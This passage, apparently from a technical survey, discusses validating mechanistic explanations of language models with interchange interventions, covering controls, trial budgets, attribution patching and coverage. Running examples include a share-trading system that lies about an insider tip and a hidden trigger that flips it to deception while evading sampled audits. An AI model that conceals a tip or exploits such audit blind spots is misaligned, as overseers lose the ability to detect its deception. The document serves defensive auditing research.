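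Running the search on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score the search can produce by itself. Wu and colleagues ran this control in the Alpaca study, where Boundless DAS scored up to 0.69 on an untrained model of the same design. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.66. The maps found on the untrained model scored 0 on every transfer test and on a second untrained model with different random weights. Geiger and colleagues found that linear maps scored higher on untrained networks as the hidden layers grew much larger than the input, which is a reason to run this control on big models.

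*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. If the real network scores higher than each of 20 randomised versions, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For DAS, the auditor should repeat the whole search on each randomised version. Randomly rotating the real network's activations is not a fair substitute, because a new search could learn to undo the rotation.

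The untrained copy is an incomplete control because it lacks the large amount of organised information that a trained network contains but may not use for the behaviour in question. The auditor should therefore also test an algorithm known to be wrong, using the same map and trained network. If the wrong algorithm passes, the test is too easy.

Even if one algorithm fails the test, the test may still be too easy for others. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, an algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 0.50 even with non-linear maps, but maps of the same type scored over 0.80 for the two-pairs algorithm on an untrained network. An auditor who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the maps were safely limited. Further tests suggested that the maps lacked the capacity to fit the first-object algorithm.

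| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type of map fixed in advance | Adding flexibility until the candidate passes | Variables that this type of map cannot find |
| Held-out inputs of new kinds | Memorised examples | Pathways that work on every input but are normally inactive |
| Swap of the whole state | Treating an inflated effect as stronger evidence | Whether the network uses the direction |
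| Untrained networks | Scores that the search can produce from random structure | Information that training created but the behaviour does not use |
| A known wrong algorithm | A test that accepts that algorithm too | Other wrong algorithms |
| Plausible rivals | Rivals that make different predictions and fail | Rivals that tie, and those nobody has proposed |

Plausible rivals need the most thought. For *R*, one rival hypothesis is that the direction represents whether the model treats the scenario as fiction. The auditor could test this with pairs that differ in what the manager knows but are equally realistic, and with pairs that differ only in realism. If the direction carries *R*, intervening on it should change the report in the first set but not in the second.

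Several explanations may still remain, as both XOR algorithms did. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, one reason is that neural networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. More varied interventions can distinguish some of the candidates, but preferring the simplest explanation will not always decide between the rest. The auditor should then report all the remaining explanations, along with the assumptions behind the search, and rely only on predictions that they share. If one explanation predicts that the system will admit the tip in a new situation and another predicts that it will deny it, the auditor has no validated prediction for that situation.

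## How many interventions an audit needs and what they cost

An auditor who has an alignment map still has to run enough swaps to trust the score, and to repeat them for every variable and combination of variables. The audit also requires the search that produced the map and access to the weights of a model that may need a dozen or more chips to run. The compute for the swaps is the easiest of these requirements to estimate, and it is small unless the auditor needs to rule out very rare failures.

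### How many trials one score needs

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average of results that are each 0 or 1, so it has a sampling error, like an opinion poll. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trials, provided that the auditor draws them independently and fixes *n* in advance. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 740 trials. A margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so a score for a frontier model needs no more trials than a score for GPT-2.

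The formula uses the largest possible variance, so the auditor can manage with fewer trials if nearly all of them succeed. For example, 59 trials without a mismatch show with 95 per cent confidence that the IIA is at least 0.95, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. In one of the belief-tracking experiments on Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues got the predicted answer in all 80 stories. This supports an IIA of at least 0.96 for stories of that kind, if we ignore that they tested many layers.

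Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity is designed to allow such early stopping. The auditor declares which populations of inputs and swaps the score covers, then uses an interval that stays valid however often they check the results. One simple way to build such an interval is to spread the 5 per cent chance of error over all possible stopping points. This raises the number of trials needed for a 0.05 margin from about 740 to about 4,200.

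A better way uses an imaginary gambler. To test whether the true fidelity could be as low as *m*, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each trial that the score will exceed *m*. After *n* trials the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

where *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the score on trial *t* and λ<sub>t</sub> is the stake, chosen before that trial. If the true average is *m*, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who sees it reach 20 can therefore reject *m* with 95 per cent confidence and stop. With the largest stake that Asiaee allows, 0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1.025 when *m* is 0.95, so an unbroken run of about 120 successes is enough. In the experiments, an exact copy of a network took 125 trials.

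| What Asiaee certified | Trials with betting | Trials with the simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed digit classifier, fidelity of at least 0.90 | 93 | 1,219 |
| The same, at least 0.95 | 342 | 9,849 |
| 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, recovery of at least 0.90 | 102 | 1,875 |
| The same, at least 0.95 | 357 | more than 2,000 |

The digit classifier is a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its "high-level model" is a compressed version of the network that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer, rather than an algorithm a person would write. For the GPT-2 rows, which don't report IIA, Asiaee ran the indirect-object task on a corrupted prompt, restored the activations of 13 attention heads from a normal run, and measured how much of the model's usual preference for the right name came back. The average was 97 per cent.

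### What the certificate covers

The figure of 342 trials applies to mild interventions, in which each of the 256 coordinates had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped. Under these interventions, the compressed network had an estimated fidelity of 0.984. When Asiaee raised the chance to 50 per cent, the same network's estimated fidelity fell to 0.559. No compressed version reached 0.90 at that rate, and the best scored 0.689. A developer could therefore report a very good or a very bad score for the same explanation by choosing the swaps, so the auditor should fix the distribution of swaps before the test.

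Auditors might also hope to save trials by aiming at likely failures. Asiaee's method allows this by drawing, for example, 70 per cent of the swaps from the declared distribution and 30 per cent from wherever failures seem likely. It then reweights the results so that the average still refers to the declared distribution. In a comparison over five runs, this didn't save trials:

| Median number of trials | Plain sampling | Aimed using the network's weights | Aimed using earlier failures |
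|---|---|---|---|
| To show that a poor abstraction is below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| To show that a borderline abstraction is above 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Aiming may still be worthwhile for collecting examples of failure to study.

Asiaee states explicitly that certifying an average doesn't show that the explanation is the right one. The trivial model of the adding network and both XOR algorithms would all get certificates very quickly.

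### A budget for five variables

If the auditor's high-level model has five internal variables, there are 31 ways to choose one or more of them to swap. Testing every combination at 342 trials each takes about 10,600 trials.

This estimate is low because it assumes that all the swapped values come from the same source run. An auditor may want to take *R*, what the manager knows, from one run and *U*, the payoff, from another. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines interchange interventions in this broader way, with a separate source for each group of variables. Five variables then allow 202 interventions, which would take about 69,000 trials.

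The auditor also needs to correct for running many tests. Dividing the 5 per cent chance of error by 31 raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 7.1, which roughly doubles the number of trials.

The number of trials depends more on how far the explanation's fidelity exceeds the threshold. Asiaee needed 4,725 trials to certify that one abstraction, with an estimated fidelity of 0.917, met a threshold of 0.90. At that rate, 31 subsets would take about 146,000 trials. An explanation whose true fidelity is below the threshold should not pass, however many trials the auditor runs.

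Even with this many trials, the amount of computation is manageable. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With 405 billion parameters and a 1,000-token prompt, one run takes about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If each of the 10,600 trials needs a source run and a base run, the total is equivalent to about 12 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Testing for deception at the end of a long task would take more computation. If each run involved 50,000 tokens, the same number of trials would take at least 600 chip-hours.

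### Rare failures

A certified IIA of 0.95 still allows one mismatch in 20. For some safety claims, an auditor may want to show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses. If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the auditor needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million in total.

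The auditor cannot safely reduce this number by targeting suspected failures, because the dangerous cases might be ones the auditor didn't suspect. Only swaps drawn from the declared distribution therefore count towards the guarantee. If these make up 70 per cent of all swaps, the auditor needs about 4.3 million swaps in total.

Under the same assumptions, 3 million short trials would take about 3,400 chip-hours, which a large developer could supply. Finding the inputs is harder. About 1,730 inputs are enough to make 3 million ordered pairs of base and source, but pairs that share inputs are not independent, and a sample of 1,730 would almost certainly miss an input that occurs once in a million. So the auditor needs millions of separate situations, each with a trustworthy label for every variable that the test swaps.

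The explanation would also have to be almost perfect. An explanation with a fidelity of 0.984 makes about 16,000 wrong predictions in a million trials. The auditor would have to show that nearly all of these are harmless, with a separate argument for each kind of mismatch.

### Searching with gradients

The search for the variables can easily take more compute than the final test. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so looking for five variables in every layer takes 400 searches. If each search trains on 5,000 pairs, that is 2 million trials, nearly 200 times the basic testing budget. Training also requires a backward pass to compute gradients. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network and with an algorithm known to be wrong would triple the compute. Even the interventions that Geiger and colleagues ran on BERT took about 177 hours in total.

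A search over individual components is far larger. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Swapping each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each activation, it multiplies the change between the two forward passes by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a very small change in that activation.

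The estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words and gives one of them 99.75 per cent in the base run but 0.25 per cent in the source run. In the base run, its attention is nearly saturated, so small changes to its input hardly affect it. The gradient therefore predicts a fall of about 3 percentage points, when the true fall is 99.5.

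Kramár and colleagues also found components whose effects through different routes nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the second route by 10 per cent reduces the estimate to 0.1, and the search may discard the component. They developed corrections for both problems and recommend using the estimates only to shortlist components, then checking those with exact swaps. Merrill and Srivastava used attribution patching to choose the attention heads for their deception experiments.

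Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and not from the component itself. Their correction therefore adds a term for the curvature of the whole network's response:

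$$\text{effect} \approx g^{\top}d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}Hd$$

Here *d* is the change in the activation, *g* is the gradient and *H* contains the second derivatives. The first term on its own is ordinary attribution patching. For large changes, the method splits *d* into several steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Error of gradient estimate | With correction | With correction in five steps |
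|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On models with 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. An older method, integrated gradients, would have taken about 25 GPU-days. But the correction hardly helped with factual recall, and in Pythia the one-step version made the estimates worse, so an auditor can't assume it will work for deception.

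Another approach is to use a few exact measurements to find out how wrong the estimates are. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors on a given prompt go in the same direction. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. They also tested the method on a model with 32 billion parameters. When they learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts, the error in the estimate of its average effect on factual recall fell by 75 to 79 per cent.

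These methods reduce the computation needed to choose which components to test. They can't replace the final interchange test, which checks whether the output matches an algorithm's prediction, because a gradient only estimates how much a component matters.

### Proofs instead of samples

A proof could cover every input in a stated domain, including rare ones that a sample would miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation such proofs need. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

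Proving the network's accuracy without this explanation requires running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A proof that uses the explanation can check far fewer cases, but it must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 0.999 |
| Use part of the explanation | 2<sup>25</sup> | 0.953 |
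| Use more of it | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.702 |

The middle proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The shortest proof guarantees much less, even though the networks are just as accurate. Small unexplained effects look like noise, but a proof has to allow for them all combining in the most harmful way. In a deeper network, these worst cases compound from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless. More computing power helps little with the brute-force method either, because each extra number in the list multiplies the computation it needs by more than 64.

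Researchers have also had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that spans several layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Other work gets guarantees by narrowing the claim. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, for 1,280 listed prompts. The proof applies to a modified model, because the researchers had to remove the normalisation steps and replace some attention heads with programs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs, but for vision models. *Certified Mechanistic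 Interpretability* (2026) demonstrates its multi-layer method on an artificial transformer with up to four layers, and doesn't cover replacing one word with another. None of these results is close to a proof about deception in a frontier model.

### Paying for an abstraction once

An auditor who expects to ask many similar questions could build a high-level model once and then run it in place of the original. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They wanted to know how often the generator depicts a lawyer, a librarian or a scientist as a man, and how this changes with the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

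The generator starts from random noise and refines it in 50 steps. Rahman and colleagues reduced the state at each step to a score for how masculine the person in the picture looks, then trained a small transformer to predict how this score develops. For each prompt, they first had to generate 6,000 images with the full model. After that, a sample from the small model took 0.259 seconds instead of 5.035, or 95 per cent less time. Ignoring training time, the method starts to save time after about 6,300 further samples per prompt, which is six or seven guidance scales at the audit's 1,000 samples per scale.

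The team tested the small model on guidance scales unseen in training. In 18 of 24 combinations of prompt and scale, the difference between its scores and the full model's was within the range that resampling the full model's scores would usually produce. The largest average distance between the two sets of scores was 0.093, for the scientist prompt. The audit tolerated a deviation of only 0.10 from an equal split, and its confidence intervals accounted for random sampling but not for this mismatch. It found violations for the lawyer and the librarian, and was inconclusive for the scientist.

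This causal abstraction is too limited for an audit of deception because the intervention changes a setting of the generator rather than swapping its internal states. Rahman and colleagues also found that two images with almost the same score partway through generation could end up with very different final scores, so the score leaves out information that affects the result. A high-level model like this can answer the question it was built for, but it could wrongly predict the effect of swapping internal states.

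### Access to large models

The largest model in the interchange experiments described so far is Llama-3.1-405B. Prakash and colleagues ran it using NNsight, a free software library for reading and changing a model's activations, with the weights rounded to 8 bits each. The weights alone take up about 405 gigabytes at that precision and twice that at the usual 16 bits, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory.

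*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the library and its shared computing service. A researcher writes the intervention in a few lines of code and sends it to the service. The service applies it to a copy of the model that is already running and returns the requested results. Many researchers can share the same copy, so none of them needs to load or store the weights. The team built the service partly because interpretability research lagged behind the models people use. In their survey, about 61 per cent of the papers published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

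This solves the engineering problem for open-weight models. For a closed model, an outside auditor still needs the developer's cooperation. The developer could offer a similar service that runs the auditor's interventions without sharing the weights.

### Which costs more compute removes

With more computing power, an auditor could run more trials, test every combination of variables, search more layers and replace many gradient estimates with exact swaps. If the auditor tests 10,000 candidates instead of one, correcting for the wider search raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 12.9, so each candidate needs only about 3.5 times as many trials for the same margin.

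More compute does not give an outsider access to a closed model, determine which population of swaps to test, separate two explanations that make the same predictions in every test, or correct the labels. If some labels are wrong, running 18,400 trials instead of 740 will only measure a misleading score more precisely.

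## How much of a model's behaviour a validated explanation covers

A high average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide failures that cluster on one kind of input, and running more trials doesn't reveal them. An auditor therefore needs to know an explanation's coverage, the share of the relevant behaviour and inputs on which tests have shown it to hold.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions support claims about average effects over a set of prompts. They say it is largely impossible to verify, without controlled supervision, what a model would have done on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody ran. Interchange tests also cover only the internal states that the network's own inputs can produce, and combinations of those states made by swapping. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*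 treats a match on these states as a weaker relation than a match on arbitrary states, so a good score doesn't show that the explanation holds when someone steers the model's activations.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps work

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find the inputs on which an explanation holds. It has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the explanation and not against the network's ability.
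2. Find a candidate alignment map, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Swap between every pair of inputs in both directions. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and join two points if both swaps give the predicted output. Then look for large groups in which nearly every pair is joined.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully joined group is computationally very hard, and a few isolated failures would split an otherwise good group. Li and colleagues therefore accept a group if at least 98 per cent of its pairs are joined. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, repeatedly add the input that keeps the group densest, and keep the largest group they find. They then remove that group and search the remaining inputs in the same way. The inputs left at the end are the badly explained ones.

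Two inputs are joined only if the swap succeeds in both directions, so the share of joined pairs is usually lower than the IIA. If each direction succeeded independently 90 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of pairs would be joined. Building the graph also takes a lot of computation, with 261,632 swaps for 512 inputs.

### Recovering a formula from a score of 0.78

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to judge strings of six symbols. The right answer is "true" if (*A* and *B*) or *C* holds, where

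- *A* means that the third and fifth symbols differ,
- *B* means that the first and sixth differ, and
- *C* means that the second and fourth match.

The network reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, but it could have done so with a different, logically equivalent formula, (*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*).

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a poor high-level model, whose only variable is the final answer. At one location in layer 7 it had an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs, one group consisted mostly of strings for which "*A* and *B*" is false, and the other of strings for which it is true. This makes sense if the location holds *C* and not the final answer. Suppose that it holds exactly *C*, and that *A*, *B* and *C* are each true half the time:

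| "*A* and *B*" in the base and source | Share of pairs | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 56.25% | 100% |
| True in both | 6.25% | 100% |
| Different | 37.5% | 50% |

The average is 0.81, close to the measured score. This single number does not show that the explanation is perfect within each group but no better than chance between groups.

Li and colleagues then added "*A* and *B*" as a variable and repeated the process. DAS found one location that represented it almost perfectly and an earlier one that represented it only partly. Sorting the inputs at the earlier location separated them by *A*. After two rounds, the researchers had recovered the formula (*A* and *B*) or *C* and ruled out the alternative.

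Of the two original groups, the one where "*A* and *B*" is true is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final answer there is always true and swapping the value of "*A* and *B*" within the group never changes the prediction. The other group is informative because its answer still depends on *C*.

### An explanation that fails in the middle of a list

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model. Each prompt contained ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. This mechanism resembles the pointers that Prakash and colleagues found in stories with two characters.

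Only 24 per cent of the pairs were joined. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last, while the hypothesis usually failed for the fourth to the ninth. A rule based on position alone picked out a region with an IIA of 0.90, and a classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder reached 0.98.

If questions about all ten statements are equally common, the position rule covers 40 per cent of inputs, so the base and the source both fall inside the region in only 16 per cent of random pairs. A classifier can also raise its score by admitting fewer inputs, so an auditor should always report a region's size alongside its IIA.

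Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this failure by examining positions one at a time, and they went on to repair the explanation. Suppose the base prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. Copying the state at the last word from the source into the base has a different result for each thing the state might carry:

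| What the copied state carries | Answer on the base |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | tea |
| The position of the statement (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

The models used all three kinds of information. With 20 statements, position alone accounted for only about 20 per cent of the results in the middle of the list, where the model often chose a nearby item instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one high-level model, with weights that depend on where the statement appears. Its predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, on a scale where 1 is identical. The position-only hypothesis scored 0.44, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the answers. The comparison used probabilities averaged over 150 interventions at a time, so it does not show that the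 combined model predicts individual answers this well.

The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks. But its proportions changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between the statements. With 10,000 tokens of this filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first statement. An auditor who validated the explanation only on short prompts would not have covered long ones.

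### When a good region is uninformative

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. They used a version of DAS that trains a swap to change the language while leaving the city's country, continent, coordinates and time zone unchanged. The trained swap had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent on new examples. The graph joined about 10 per cent of pairs and contained two dense groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent.

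A swap between two Spanish-speaking cities should leave the answer as Spanish, so the high scores for the two major languages provide little evidence that the model uses these directions to represent language. Li and colleagues conclude that the search had isolated language from the other facts only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. A classifier could still predict an input's group with 90 per cent accuracy, so accurate classification does not show that a region is meaningful. When scoring a region, the auditor should count only pairs for which the explanation predicts that the swap will change the output.

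Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable. They warn that with several interacting variables, it may be hard to find any large group with a high IIA. The model of deception in the share-trading scenario has three input variables, and its rule depends on all of them.

### The widest tests so far

Researchers have been testing single explanations across many tasks since at least 2023. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks that include answering questions about a story, translating names, recalling facts and reading code. Each prompt contains a context, such as a story, and a request, such as the name of the city where it takes place. The explanation they tested is a high-level model that first processes the request and then looks up the answer in the context.

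Researchers tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. When they copied the middle-layer state at the last word of one prompt into the model's run on a second prompt, the model usually answered the first prompt's request using the second prompt's context. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer. In 91 of 106 combinations of model and task, it was more than 85 per cent of the way from random guessing to the model's normal accuracy.

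That score averages three swaps, and only the one in the middle layers tests whether the request is separate from the context. The early swap should change nothing and the late one should replace the whole answer. Variengien and Winsor chose the layers for these two swaps by finding where those results already occurred. If both scored 100 per cent, the average would reach 85 even if the middle swap scored only 55. A separate measure of the middle swap alone is more reassuring. The swap preserved at least 70 per cent of the correct answer's usual probability in 98 of the 106 combinations.

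The explanation covers so many tasks partly because it is coarse. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor looked for the components that contributed most directly to the answer. On average, only 18 per cent of these components were the same for two different inputs, compared with at least 73 per cent when the measurement was repeated on the same input. One attention head contributed to the answer only when the city was Cusco. An auditor who needs a detailed explanation may therefore have to accept one that covers a much smaller range of inputs.

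More recent work has extended finer-grained tests across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied three grammatical constructions across 15 languages, using four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. For example, they looked for a single direction that controls whether a model continues "The man near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". They did not test every construction in every language, since Chinese, for instance, has no grammatical number.

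Directions learned in one language also worked in others, and they worked better when the languages had similar syntax. Coverage therefore declined gradually as the inputs became less like those used in the search. Boguraev and colleagues measured changes in the odds of each word rather than IIA, so their results can't be compared directly with ORION's.

### Inputs that the model gets wrong

All this work is about grammar, facts and finding information in a text. It is hard to extend to an audit partly because researchers often leave out the inputs on which a model fails. Li and colleagues kept only correct answers, as Mueller and colleagues did in their benchmark. Boguraev and colleagues filtered their training examples the same way. ORION's results include only combinations in which the model was right more than 70 per cent of the time.

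Filtering out inputs the model gets wrong is sensible for research, because a swap is hard to interpret if the network can't do the task. But it can remove a large share of the inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 65 per cent of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, so filtering would remove the other 35 per cent. If a validated region then contained 40 per cent of the remaining questions, the explanation would cover 26 per cent of the original set, however high its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

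If an audit for deception counts honest reports as the "correct" answers, keeping only the inputs that the system answers correctly discards every lie. The auditor should instead keep the inputs on which the system misbehaves and test a high-level model that predicts the misbehaviour.

### Free text

IIA requires a way to decide whether two outputs are the same. In ORION, every answer is a single token, and the grammar tests compare the probabilities of two words. A system that writes a report to its manager could admit to a tip in thousands of ways, or only hint at it.

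Huang and colleagues show that the accuracy of predictions can depend heavily on how outputs are compared. They tried to predict whether Llama would correctly say that a price lay within a range after they changed the currency symbol. When they compared the first few tokens of the outputs, their predictions scored 0.624, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they first used a rule to extract the answer from the text, predictions from the same internal variables scored 0.856.

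An auditor could use another AI model to label each report as an admission or a denial. The IIA would then also be affected by that model's labelling errors, and would cover only the distinction between admissions and denials. An explanation might perfectly predict whether the system mentions a tip, but not whether it describes the tip misleadingly.

### Agents that act over many steps

AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, which creates a further problem because each action changes the next input. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page, but it often chose one that wasn't on the list. When looking for a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box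 that did not exist. Across 300 attempts at tasks, it invented 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions in this way.

A probe could predict these mistakes before the agent began writing its action, scoring 0.80 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Steering along a direction learned by a probe corrected up to 85 per cent of the invented actions but turned 7 per cent of valid actions into invented ones. At those rates, steering would correct about 574 of the 2,071 actions and spoil about 98 valid ones. But the direction lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues changed only the format of the action list.

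The researchers had much less success explaining the mistakes. Changing the strength of selected attention heads and MLPs corrected at most 8.9 per cent of them. The action list clearly influenced the agent, but its importance varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its record of past actions when the researchers corrupted the list. A high-level model in which the agent always reads its choice from the list would be wrong about those steps.

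An interchange intervention also needs two comparable runs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching runs by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen, but this produced an invented action in only 38 per cent of cases. After one step, the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Similarly, if an auditor swaps *R*, what the manager knows, the share-trading system might admit the tip at once, ask a question or sell the shares, and each choice leads to a different conversation.

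The auditor could freeze the history and test one decision at a time. This makes the swap well defined, but the explanation then covers single decisions rather than whole tasks. If it correctly predicts 98 per cent of decisions and its errors are independent, it would predict every decision in a 50-step task only 36 per cent of the time. The auditor would also need to sample histories from every stage of the task, since an explanation validated on the first step may not hold on the fortieth.

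### A trigger in one input in 100,000

A rare failure, such as one set off by the kind of hidden trigger researchers plant in model organisms, barely affects the average. Suppose the share-trading system reports every tip honestly unless the prompt contains a certain supplier's name, which appears in one prompt in 100,000. When the name appears, the system denies every tip. The auditor tests the rule that the system reports tips honestly, and the rule holds for every prompt without the name.

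About two pairs in 100,000 contain the name in the base or the source. Even if all of those swaps failed, the IIA would be 0.99998. If the auditor runs 740 trials, with new inputs each time, the name has a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing. With 18,400 trials the chance is 31 per cent, and if it did appear, the auditor would probably see a single mismatch, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Ruling out a failure this rare takes about 150,000 trials without a mismatch.

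Sorting the inputs into groups wouldn't help much. A graph of 512 inputs has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including the name. If the auditor had kept only correct answers, they would have removed every prompt on which the trigger caused a lie.

If a name that triggers a failure appears in one in 100,000 of the auditor's sample inputs, a system that handles a million requests a day would receive it about ten times a day at the same rate. Someone who knew about the trigger could put the name in every prompt, so the failure rate for that user could be 100 per cent. Real use may look very different from the auditor's sample.

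The auditor could report the worst result instead of the average. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), earlier measures of error typically fix one environment and take the average or the worst case over interventions. The paper introduces a measure that also covers a range of environments. An auditor might define one environment for each group of customers and report the lowest score. This would reveal the trigger if one group dealt with that supplier every day, but not if the supplier's name was missing from all the environments.

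### Evidence that mechanisms predict unfamiliar behaviour

There is also evidence that a validated explanation can be useful beyond the inputs used to find it. Huang and colleagues located variables on familiar prompts, then used them to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's state from the new prompt into runs on several older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the copied state produces the result the high-level model predicts, the new answer is probably correct too. If not, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

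The tests covered five tasks, each with two kinds of change to the prompts. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods'. The table gives one setting for each task. "Confidence" is the best result from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output. The probe read the model's state at the last token of the prompt.

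| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Facts about cities, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| General knowledge, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
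| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

On familiar prompts, the probe for the price task scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. Changing the currency symbol reduced the probe to little better than guessing but hardly affected the simulation. This supports the idea that variables the model uses are more dependable than features that merely correlate with its answers.

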